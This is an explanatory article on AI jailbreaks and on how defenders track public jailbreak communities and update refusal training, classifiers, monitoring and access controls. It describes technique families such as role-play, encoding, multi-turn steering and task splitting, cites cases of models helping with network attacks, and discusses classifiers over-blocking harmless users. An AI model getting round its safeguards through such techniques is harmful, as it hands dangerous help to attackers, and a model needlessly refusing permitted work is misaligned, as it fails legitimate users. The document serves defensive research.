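# Tracking jailbreaks of AI models and updating the defences against them

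## What a jailbreak is and what defenders can change

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do something its safeguards were meant to block. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, write code and increasingly operate other software for their users. Developers want these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Safeguards are all the measures that serve this purpose, including training a model to refuse and restricting who may use it. Researchers have shown ways around safeguards since the AI boom began in late 2022, and The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that new loopholes have kept appearing as companies closed old ones.

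Some writers call a jailbreak a "bypass", and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the two words as synonyms. It concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended for nearly three weeks in June 2026 after a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict the model. People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic excludes techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), because it publishes those prompts itself. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a claimed bypass that Anthropic declined to call a jailbreak.

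### Prompt injection and altered open models

In a jailbreak, the person typing wants the forbidden output. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the model reads while working for somebody else, who is usually the victim. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, measures prompt injection as a separate risk, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the two in separate sections of its chapter on robustness. In Gray Swan's injection tests, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a series of up to 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. These figures don't measure either model's resistance to jailbreaks. Older documents mix the terms. According to Biometric Update, the US Government Accountability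 Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used "prompt injection" in 2024 for a user recasting a forbidden question as a request for a story, which people would now call a jailbreak.

The other neighbouring problem is open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who has the weights can retrain or edit them until the model stops refusing, and The Indian Express reported that this now takes very little effort. People can run these models without a provider, so nobody can patch their copies, monitor their traffic or close their accounts. The defences described below therefore apply to models that a company runs on its own servers. Their effect is limited, because someone refused by one model can use an open model or a less careful provider instead.

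### The main families, and why they work

In role-play, the user asks the model to answer as a character or professional to whom the usual rules supposedly do not apply. Disguised or encoded wording hides a request behind odd spelling, another language, a cipher or a literary style. Multi-turn steering starts with innocent questions and moves towards the forbidden subject over several exchanges. Splitting breaks a harmful task into parts that each look harmless alone. Machine-optimised text comes from a program that searches for strings that disrupt the model's refusal and are often meaningless to a human reader.

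These families are old and well documented, and they still work. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* describes a GAO test of the spring 2026 versions of four popular chatbots. All four refused at first, then complied when testers used familiar techniques.

A model trained only to learn patterns in internet text will answer almost any request. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, a method that rewards the responses they want, using thousands of requests that the model should decline. The model learns from these examples to recognise other forbidden requests, but The Indian Express calls the method only partly effective. The model has also learned to follow instructions and be useful, and Kumari, in *Explained* (2026), places jailbreaks in the gap between this aim and that of refusing forbidden requests. The attacker presents a forbidden request in a form that the model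 treats as acceptable.

Training uses a finite set of examples, so it can't cover every way of wording a request. Researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by putting requests into verse. One of them, Piercosma Bisconti, told The Indian Express that almost any change of style could do the same. This suggests that the training covers too few styles and that a patch for poetry alone would fix little.

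Even with better coverage, the text of a request often does not show whether it is harmful. Professional security testers break into systems with their owners' permission, using the same methods as criminals. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and a model generally has only the user's word for both. GAO likewise traces misuse to the difficulty these systems have in telling harmless requests from malicious ones. In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX found that claiming a professional purpose was enough to get Claude to help attack a network. The weakness was still there weeks after the firm reported it, and The Indian Express pointed out that fixing it could also stop companies from testing their own defences.

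A model's output varies from one run to the next, so a prompt that fails once may succeed when the attacker repeats it or changes it slightly. The resulting weakness seems to be widespread. MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under jailbreak attack than in the ordinary safety test.

### The layers a provider can change

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, published the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* in 2025. The report concentrates on measures that change the model itself (model-level) and measures that surround it (system-level). A provider can usually alter system-level measures without changing the model.

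Refusal training is part of the model itself, so changing it means producing a new version and checking that nothing else got worse. This is probably slow in most cases, but fixing a single gap can be faster. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's flagship model before its release in November. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one benchmark on biological misuse. The testers reported preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated configurations on 6 November, and found that an updated variant refused every request in that benchmark. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the outer filters had been making up for weak refusal training, and a test of the whole product would have missed the weakness. When refusal training goes too far, the model also refuses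 users whose harmless questions resemble forbidden ones.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model. They read requests (input classifiers) or answers (output classifiers) and block those that look harmful. Because they are separate from the model, a developer can retrain a classifier without retraining the model. In June 2026, Anthropic produced a classifier against one reported technique in about two weeks. Checking every request and answer takes extra computing power, which the provider pays for. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a design that cut this overhead by a factor of 5.4 at similar robustness, and further savings from using probes that read the model's internal signals.

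Classifiers also affect legitimate users. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls these blocked requests the safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the June classifier flagged still more routine coding and debugging. Safeguards meant to stop people from making biological weapons also affected people asking about their symptoms or lab results, through "fallbacks", in which the system hands a query to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing.

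Offline monitoring means searching past conversations for misuse. It cannot stop the first harmful answer, but it can reveal that misuse got past the other defences. Analysts can presumably change what they search for within hours, because the product doesn't have to change. Anthropic used this method to discover that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies. The provider does most of the work, and experts told The Indian Express that the volume of activity makes the method unreliable.

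Access controls determine who gets which version of a model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI at first reserved the advanced cybersecurity uses of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers. A provider can tighten such rules in a day, but loosening them takes longer because somebody has to vet the applicants. The burden seems likely to fall hardest on independent researchers and small firms with no existing relationship to the company. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its stricter default limits for GPT-6.2 hold back some legitimate vulnerability research.

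Account enforcement is quick and targets one user at a time. The provider can ban an account or make the model refuse a broader range of requests from it, as OpenAI does with accounts it assesses as higher risk. Mistakes hurt customers who are wrongly suspected, and a determined attacker may open another account.

Developers stack these layers in the hope that an attacker who gets past one will be stopped by the next, an approach they call defence in depth, but the layers can share weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found jailbreaks that worked against OpenAI's monitoring systems themselves. Its tests produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Defenders do not always need a new classifier to respond to a new jailbreak, and OpenAI responded to the reports with a mixture of product engineering, changes to policy enforcement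 and further classifier training.

### Measuring the defence

Testers need two numbers to judge any of these layers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that produce the forbidden behaviour. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard flags or blocks. If 10 of a tester's 200 jailbreak attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 5%. If the system also blocks 20 of the tester's 1,000 harmless requests, the false positive rate is 2%.

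Both figures can mislead because they look small. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 15 times would have about a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this only gives a sense of scale. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A 2% false positive rate would block almost 20,000 of the harmless requests, so nearly all blocked requests would be harmless.

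A low attack success rate is also easy to achieve if harmless requests are ignored, since a system that refused everything would score zero. Kumari cites Anthropic's result that its classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The value of that improvement depends on how many harmless requests the classifiers also blocked. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of just over 1,000 adversarial prompts written by experts, accounts for this by pairing each prompt with a harmless counterpart and scoring models on both.

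### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Attack success rates are also a poor measure of how much one jailbreak unlocks. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour. Anthropic says the mildest cases reach only into the safety margin and yield something that was probably harmless anyway, while others draw out a particular harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe that an attacker can reuse throughout a long harmful process, for which a single bad answer would not be enough.

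Testers differ on what counts as a universal jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) uses the term for a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. By that measure, FAR.AI's tests found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a working one cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The same search found none in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so FAR.AI's failure to find one is best read as the result of one fairly basic search using publicly documented techniques.

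### The defender's cycle

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and it expects that people will eventually find universal ones. A company has an interest in setting expectations low, but GAO, which does not sell AI models, also cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, as concluding that no AI system can be fully secured.

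Defenders respond to jailbreaks in a repeating cycle. They look for new ones in public forums and in their own traffic, and take reports from outsiders. They rate each one, because a narrow trick that yields textbook material does not deserve the same response as a universal jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum published a first common scale for these ratings in November 2026. Defenders then choose which layer to change. They have to test the change on harmless requests as well as attacks, including old attacks, since a fix for one jailbreak can reopen another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against GPT-6 Astra for this purpose. Defenders also have to keep watching after a fix, because attackers adapt and the model itself changes. Infobae reported that in early tests GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks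 less well than GPT-6 Astra had, and that OpenAI had to adjust the new models' refusal limits.

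## Collecting jailbreaks from public communities

An in-the-wild jailbreak is one that ordinary users made and shared, rather than one that researchers produced in a laboratory study. A public tracker is a dated collection of such jailbreaks, with notes on where each one appeared and whether it still works. Forums and chat groups are an easy place for defenders to start looking, because many people who find jailbreaks want an audience. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found that many people jailbreak to explore boundaries, entertain themselves or get information the system had refused them. A defender can learn from a public post that a technique exists and how people word it, but not how many readers went on to use it.

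Two research teams have described trackers in enough detail for others to copy. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built JailbreakHub, gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) automated more of the work and ended up with 198 prompts from January to May 2025. Developers have since replaced the models that both teams tested, so the success rates are out of date, but the steps still apply: choosing sources, collecting posts, picking out the jailbreaks, removing duplicates, grouping variants, dating each group and testing samples.

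### Choosing the sources

Shen and colleagues ranked subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) by how often posts mentioned ChatGPT, and kept three. They also searched a public directory of Discord servers (chat groups that people join by invitation), inspected the 20 largest results and kept six that had channels for sharing prompts. They added three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They found 509 jailbreaks on the websites, 469 on Discord, 425 on Reddit and only two in the datasets.

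The team's main finding about platforms was a move towards prompt-sharing websites. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks, but from September, websites supplied more than 75%. The move is probably real, but it may be narrower than these figures suggest. Two of the three websites had yielded no prompts since June, so all the website jailbreaks in the last months of the study came from FlowGPT. Three of the six Discord servers yielded none after September, and anyone who moved to a Discord server outside the sample would have appeared to leave Discord.

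In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had supplied 225 of the 1,405 jailbreaks. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), the forum had more than 229,000 users by then, up from 13,500 when Shen and colleagues counted them. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reports that Reddit relied on its rule against breaking the site. A well-known jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Liberator then spotted a change in X's terms of service, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, that forbids jailbreaking meant to override safety controls. PiunikaWeb, which reported the change, also reports that displaced Reddit users are filling up Discord servers, but it gives no source.

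The best public description of how jailbreakers used different platforms in 2026 comes from Open Measures, a company that monitors fringe platforms. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports that the company found people discovering jailbreaks on 4chan, developing them together on Discord and selling them on Telegram. They use X for promotion, often linking to the Discord groups, although the researcher called this part a subjective reading. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* covers a year of monitoring to July 2026, which found jailbreak activity in forums, GitHub repositories (where programmers share code), Telegram channels, direct messages and marketplace-style conversations. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* draws on more than 7,400 posts from underground forums and Telegram channels on several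 topics, including jailbreaking.

These security companies sell monitoring, so they have a reason to describe a large and spreading market. None of the three accounts supports a ranking of platforms by number of working jailbreaks. All three include Telegram, which neither academic team sampled. A team starting to track jailbreaks now would want Discord, Telegram, 4chan, GitHub and X on its list, and would still check what remains on Reddit. It should also review the list every few months and record when it added or lost each source, because otherwise a change in the list looks like a change in jailbreak activity.

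Some 2026 collections draw on research papers instead of public communities. One is Promptfoo's *LM Security DB*, a running database of published attacks that often lists the models tested. Defenders can use it to follow academic work, but an entry is not evidence that ordinary users have adopted the technique.

### Collecting posts and picking out the jailbreaks

For each post, a tracker should store the full text, the source, the posting date, the collection date, the model the poster claims to have jailbroken, any tags, and the votes or replies. It also needs a way to link posts from the same account without exposing the person behind it. Gasmi and colleagues replaced each identity with a code that stayed the same across posts. Shen and colleagues did not try to identify anyone.

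Identifying which posts contain jailbreaks is harder than collecting the posts. Shen and colleagues relied on the labels users gave their own posts. On two of the subreddits, they took posts with tags marking a jailbreak or bypass, and on r/ChatGPTJailbreak they treated every post as a candidate. On the websites, they searched tags, titles and text for the word "jailbreak", except on JailbreakChat, where they took everything. They then used software to extract the prompts from the Reddit posts, and two of the researchers reviewed the results.

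Users' labels are unreliable, since people may call a harmless role-play a jailbreak to attract readers or share a working jailbreak under an innocent title. Jailbreaks with innocent titles are hard to detect with software, because most of the jailbreaks in this collection were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, which also ask the model to play a character.

The share of prompts counted as jailbreaks depends on how the team collected from each source. All 176 prompts from r/ChatGPT counted as jailbreaks because the team relied on labels and looked only under the relevant tag. On FlowGPT, where the team also collected ordinary prompts, 405 of 8,754 prompts (4.6%) were jailbreaks. The overall share of 9.3% therefore should not be read as the proportion of jailbreaks among the prompts people post.

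To check the labels, three people independently sorted a random sample of 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests that the three shared an idea of what a jailbreak is, but it doesn't measure how often the users' tags were right. To show that, a tracker has to report how many of the sampled posts the reviewers classified differently from the users.

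Gasmi and colleagues used a two-stage filter. Their software checked its sources every hour and scored posts against a list of 127 terms related to attacks on AI systems. Posts that scored high enough went to a language model, which judged whether they described a real weakness and how much harm it could do. They designed the list to grow as new slang appeared. The keyword stage can still miss techniques that people discuss in words not yet on the list, and these would enter the data only once somebody described them in familiar terms. A simple way to check for this is to read a few hundred rejected posts by hand every month and count the jailbreaks among them.

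In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi and colleagues describe the filter as cutting about 2.1 million posts a day to 43,000 candidates and then to 2,800 unique vulnerabilities. But the study rests on 352 candidates from five months. The larger numbers may describe what the system was designed to handle, and only the 352 candidates are evidence about what people were posting.

### Removing duplicates and grouping variants

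People copy jailbreaks, change a few lines and post them again. It makes sense to merge these copies into one entry for counting, because counting each as a new jailbreak would show a surge whenever one prompt became popular. The entry should still list the date and source of every sighting, so that there is a record of how the prompt spread.

Shen and colleagues compared every pair of their 1,405 jailbreaks by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Analysts usually scale this by length, giving a similarity of 1 − d/L, where d is the edit distance and L is the length of the longer text. For example, two 1,000-character prompts that differ by 200 edits have a similarity of 0.8. The team linked any two prompts whose similarity was above 0.5, then used the Louvain algorithm, a standard clustering method for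 networks, to find groups of prompts with many links among themselves and few to the rest.

The result was 131 clusters. The paper confusingly calls them "jailbreak communities", although they are groups of similar texts, not people. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts and two sources. The larger clusters lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts and seven sources. Most of the later tests were based on the 11 largest.

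The number 131 depends on the threshold, since a stricter one would split groups and a looser one would merge them. Edit distance also fails to group a translated or completely rewritten jailbreak with the original, because almost every character changes. *PrompTrend* handles this better by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and merging texts whose lists are similar (a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more). That reduced 312 readable files to 198 distinct prompts.

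Either method can produce wrong groups without raising an error. Many single-member groups suggest that the threshold is too strict, or that people are rewording jailbreaks faster than the software can match them. One very large group suggests that the method has merged unrelated jailbreaks, perhaps because many of them share a stock opening paragraph. A person should check a few pairs just above and just below the threshold before anyone publishes a count.

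Grouping jailbreaks by text also reveals little about the techniques they use. *Jailbreak Prompts and Malicious Queries* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorted 448 in-the-wild jailbreaks into five categories and ten patterns. A tracker can use text groups to follow one prompt as it spreads, and technique families to notice when unrelated prompts depend on the same weakness.

### Dating the first appearance

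A tracker can only establish when a jailbreak first appeared in the places it monitors, but its users will tend to read this as the date of invention. The best-known early jailbreak, which asked ChatGPT to play a character named DAN ("do anything now"), shows the difference. Shen and colleagues first saw it on 8 January 2023, on one of the subreddits they monitored. Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT* credits it to a Reddit user who had the idea in December 2022. The error is only a few weeks for this jailbreak, which became famous in public.

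The delay can be much longer for jailbreaks that start in closed groups. In JailbreakHub, prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One set of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Comments on Discord suggested a reason, as users had asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Monitoring only Reddit would have dated the first appearance of those prompts almost five months late.

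*PrompTrend* attributes the first sightings of 85 of its 198 prompts (42.9%) to Discord, 31.3% to Reddit, 18.2% to GitHub and 7.6% to security forums. These shares add up to 100%, so none were attributed to X, although the system monitored it. The study took one snapshot and left the tracking of spread over time to future work. The 42.9% is therefore the share of the collection that the software found on Discord, and it doesn't establish that those jailbreaks began there. It would probably have been different if the team had watched more Reddit forums or fewer Discord servers.

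Trackers can also count old prompts as new. Suppose that in March a tracker adds a Discord server with a two-year archive containing 300 jailbreaks, and records the date of collection as the date of first appearance. Its chart will show 300 new jailbreaks for March, even though they were posted over the previous two years. Reposts cause the same error on a smaller scale, as when a user renames an old prompt for the launch of a new model.

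Signs of these mistakes include new entries that cluster on the day a source was added, closely match entries from a year before, or mention a model that is no longer offered. Groups first seen on the first day of collection are also suspect, because they were probably already circulating. Keeping the posting date and the collection date in separate columns prevents most of these mistakes. In the remaining cases, an accurate entry records the jailbreak as "seen by" a certain date and leaves its origin open.

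### Testing whether the prompts work

A jailbreak posted on a forum may not work, so the tracker's operators test it by combining it with a fixed set of forbidden requests and running the resulting prompts on named versions of current models. They need the provider's permission or a research agreement, because testing without one breaks the terms of service of at least some companies.

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 30 questions for each of 13 forbidden subjects, 390 in all, and checked by hand that they were relevant. From each of the 11 largest groups they chose five prompts: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They asked every question five times with each of the 55 prompts, giving 107,250 samples. A sample counted as a success only if the model answered the question, so a general description of the subject didn't qualify. They also asked the questions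 without a jailbreak. Later they repeated the test on two newer versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and they also tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups.

| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | Question asked plainly | 55 prompts from the largest groups | 129 prompts from smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

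The column for plain questions shows that in March the model already answered 41% of the supposedly forbidden questions without a jailbreak, mostly in areas such as political lobbying and financial advice. Without this control, a tracker would have attributed the full 68.5% to the jailbreaks. On political lobbying, the jailbreaks did worse than plain questions because some of them made the model refuse a question it would otherwise have answered.

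By November, requests using one of these jailbreaks succeeded much less often on average than requests using none. The team tried the failed prompts with harmless questions, including simple arithmetic, and the model still refused. They concluded that OpenAI had probably introduced an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text itself. The safeguard was fragile. When the team reworded the prompts by machine, average success rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The operators of a tracker therefore can't close an entry just because the exact text fails a test. They should also test a few natural variants, which they will often already have in the same group.

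Reported success rates depend partly on subjective judgement. Gasmi and colleagues classed 44.9% of all responses as neutral (partly compliant or ambiguous) and only 2.0% as jailbreaks. Counting even a tenth of the neutral responses as jailbreaks would more than triple the success rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that even the human labels researchers use as a reference are imperfect.

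*PrompTrend* reports low success rates for prompts from every platform: 2.8% for Discord, 2.1% for Reddit, 1.7% for security forums and 1.3% for GitHub. The gap between these rates and the 68.5% in JailbreakHub isn't evidence that models had become far safer by 2025, because Gasmi and colleagues put each prompt through 71 automatic rewrites, including translations and encodings, and averaged the results over all the rewrites and nine models. A jailbreak that worked in only one of its 71 versions would score 1.4%, even if that version worked every time. The rates therefore measure how well automatic rewrites of forum prompts worked, and a prompt copied directly from Discord may succeed much more or less often.

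The differences between platforms are also small by the study's measure of effect size. Discord's lead may have more to do with what people post there than with the platform. Just over half of the Discord prompts relied on psychological pressure or emotional appeals, while two thirds of the GitHub prompts were technical. Psychological pressure and emotional appeals did better in these tests than technical disguises.

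The averages may also give extra weight to prompts that people reposted often. Testing 198 prompts in 71 versions on nine models should take about 126,500 runs. Gasmi and colleagues report 199,368 and attribute the excess to retries after technical failures. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and 312 is the number of readable files they had before removing duplicates, so they seem to have tested all of them. If so, the success rates partly measure how popular the prompts were.

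### Popularity and effectiveness

Votes and shares do not reliably show whether a jailbreak works, because a voter may have tried the prompt on a different version of the model, with a milder question, or not at all. But they are free, while testing costs money, and the earliest trackers had little else. Fortune (2023) described Jailbreak Chat (the JailbreakChat of Shen's study), a website whose founder collected prompts from Reddit and other forums and let visitors vote them up or down by how well they worked.

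Shen and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks spread further because users pass on what works, but their data only weakly support this. In March 2023, prompts from small, short-lived groups succeeded 64.4% of the time, against 68.5% for popular prompts, and 16 of the 129 small-group prompts worked more than 95% of the time. After the November update the order reversed. Three small-group prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the best popular prompt succeeded 47.7% of the time. One plausible reason is that OpenAI had also seen the popular prompts. A defender who had tested only the most widely shared jailbreaks would have missed those three.

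How long a prompt stays online can also mislead. Five of the prompts in JailbreakHub worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. This shows that a very effective jailbreak was public for eight months and that OpenAI could have found it. It doesn't show that the prompt worked for all of that time, because people don't usually take a post down when a patch defeats the prompt.

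Activity is concentrated in a few accounts. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so once. Another 28 kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. Those 28 make up 3.5% of the accounts and shared roughly 18% of the jailbreaks, if the counts don't overlap. The most active was a Discord account that shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days and soon adapted its methods to newer models such as GPT-4. Analysts' time is probably better spent following accounts like these than following vote counts, though accounts can change names and one person may run several.

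*PrompTrend* combines popularity and danger in a single score from 0 to 100. The full design has six components: potential harm, sophistication, community adoption, success across different models, survival after patches, and speed of spread. The published study used only the first three, weighted equally, so adoption counted for a third of the score. No prompt scored above 47. The correlation between score and success was 0.318, so the score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in success. Gasmi and colleagues also moved the boundaries between risk levels after finding that prompts near the top of the range worked less often than those just below. Their reported accuracy of 78% in separating low from moderate risk therefore comes from the same data they used to set the boundaries.

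A tracker should record a jailbreak's reach (accounts, sources and days in circulation) and its effectiveness (success rate, model version and test date) in separate columns, and let whoever rates the jailbreak decide how to combine them. A single blended score hides the difference defenders most need to see. A widely shared jailbreak that no longer works requires no change to the defence, while one that only three people know but that works every time may require a change this week.

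### Boasts, closed channels and stale collections

Claims without a prompt attached can't be tested, and they are common where people sell jailbreaks. The security company ZeroFox published *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* on 16 June 2026, a week after the release of Claude Fable 5. The report describes a forum user who asked whether anybody had tested an alleged jailbreak on the new Claude models, and added that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram. ZeroFox cautions that it can't always verify such information independently. Stevens describes much of the early trade in jailbreak prompts as unverified and often not working. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-criminals “Jailbreak” AI Chatbots For Malicious Ends* reports that most tools advertised as custom-built criminal AI models only passed requests to jailbroken public chatbots.

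One sign of boasting is a dataset with many mentions of jailbreaks but few distinct jailbreak texts. Other warning signs are claims dated before the public had access to the model and screenshots that circulate without the conversation they came from. Mentions shouldn't be counted as jailbreaks, but they are worth keeping in a separate table because analysts can use a burst of them to decide where to look.

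Closed channels cause the opposite error, because a public collection misses working jailbreaks that are shared only in private. Both academic teams collected from groups that an outsider could find and join. Gasmi and colleagues, who collected only in English, found no prompt in their highest risk category. They took this as a sign that severe jailbreaks are rare in public forums and that the best ones probably stay private. That may be right, but a collection from public forums can't confirm it. Their score also gives a third of its weight to community adoption, so a secret jailbreak would score lower anyway.

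Jailbreaks that experts share privately provide better evidence. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of which experienced testers had submitted to Anthropic's bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reports) or developed at the UK and US government institutes. Nineteen of the 28 disguised text with ciphers, whereas role-play and psychological pressure dominated on the two largest platforms in *PrompTrend*'s public collection. The samples are small and their compilers chose them for different purposes, so the contrast proves little about proportions, but it suggests that a public tracker will under-represent skilled attackers' methods.

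These gaps show up indirectly. If a jailbreak first appears on Reddit already polished, and the collection has no earlier drafts of it, it was probably developed somewhere the tracker doesn't cover. The same goes for a technique that appears in a private report or the provider's own traffic months before it is first seen in public. Comparing the private and public dates is about the only way to estimate how much a public tracker misses.

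Every collection also goes out of date. JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, within months of its launch. Shen and colleagues planned to refresh their data twice a year. *PrompTrend*'s design calls for new tests 7, 30, 90 and 180 days after the first, although these had not yet been run when the study was published. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studies how jailbreaks drift away from older examples, because a detector trained on last year's prompts may not recognise newer ones.

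When a source disappears, its post count drops suddenly to zero, as it did for r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, and a careless reader could mistake this for a decline in jailbreaking. It is harder to notice when a whole collection has become outdated, because success rates then fall with every new model, as they did for the 2023 prompts in November of that year, and this looks like an improvement in defences. Operators can guard against this by reporting the median age of the prompts in each test and giving a separate success rate for those first seen in the previous 90 days. If the overall rate falls while the rate for recent prompts holds steady, the models have mostly become better at resisting the older prompts in the collection.

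## Judging whether jailbreaks are spreading, changing or getting worse

People who say that jailbreaks are getting worse may mean that there are more attempts, more distinct techniques, a higher success rate, or more harm from each success. One of these can rise while another falls. For example, if a provider makes its model stricter, users get more refusals and may make more attempts while succeeding less often.

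To count attempts, analysts need a fair sample of what all users type, or a survey that repeats the same questions every year. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* reports a survey from June and July 2024 of 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. Just over a quarter said they had tried to get something the chatbot had first refused. They made up about two thirds of the people who remembered a refusal, so the number of attempts probably depends a good deal on how often models refuse. One respondent had only wanted help with a gory scene in a book. A single survey can't show a trend, and a second one would have to separate a change in people's habits from growth in the number of users.

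Counting distinct techniques requires a stable list of sources and one rule for grouping techniques, and even a good count is a poor measure of danger. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted conversations from a red-teaming challenge, in which participants tried to break a model's safeguards, into families of techniques. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51.0% of the conversations, but a different family had the highest success rate (17.2%).

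A trend in jailbreak success rates is only meaningful if testers keep the procedure the same. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how the number of attempts and the method of combining their results change the conclusions people draw from a single benchmark. Suppose a tester sends the same jailbreak ten times and gets nine refusals, each scored 0, and one fully harmful answer, scored 1. The average score is 0.1 and the highest is 1. The average estimates how reliable the jailbreak is, while the highest score estimates whether a persistent attacker would get through. Both are reasonable measures, but a chart that switched from the average to the highest score would show a tenfold rise even if the model's responses had stayed the same.

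Harm per success is the hardest of the four to track, because it depends on what people did with the answer and whether they could have found the same thing elsewhere. It can also rise while the other three stay flat. A jailbreak that works equally well on an old model and a more capable new one gives the attacker more help on the new one.

### Are jailbreaks becoming more complex?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) tests part of the common account of jailbreaking as an arms race, in which attackers invent more elaborate techniques as defenders block the old ones. It measures how complex users' messages are in six public datasets, which together contain 2,224,629 conversations.

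| Dataset | Origin | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | General public | 1,000,000 |
| WildChat | General public, using ChatGPT | 990,372 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who chose to share | 90,665 |
| GRT2 | AI Village community at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 | 72,050 |
| OASST2 | General public | 65,143 |
| GRT1 | AI Village community at DEF CON 31 | 6,399 |

The team used automatic scores for toxicity (harmful or offensive language) to decide which conversations counted as jailbreaks. They recorded a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's messages scored above 0.5, and a failed one if only the user's did. This gave 36,288 successes, 73,941 failures and 2,114,400 ordinary conversations. The team then drew a sample of 103,981 conversations, spread across the datasets and the three types, and applied twelve measures to it, including length, variety of vocabulary,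 how far a compression program could shrink the text, and how well a small language model could predict it.

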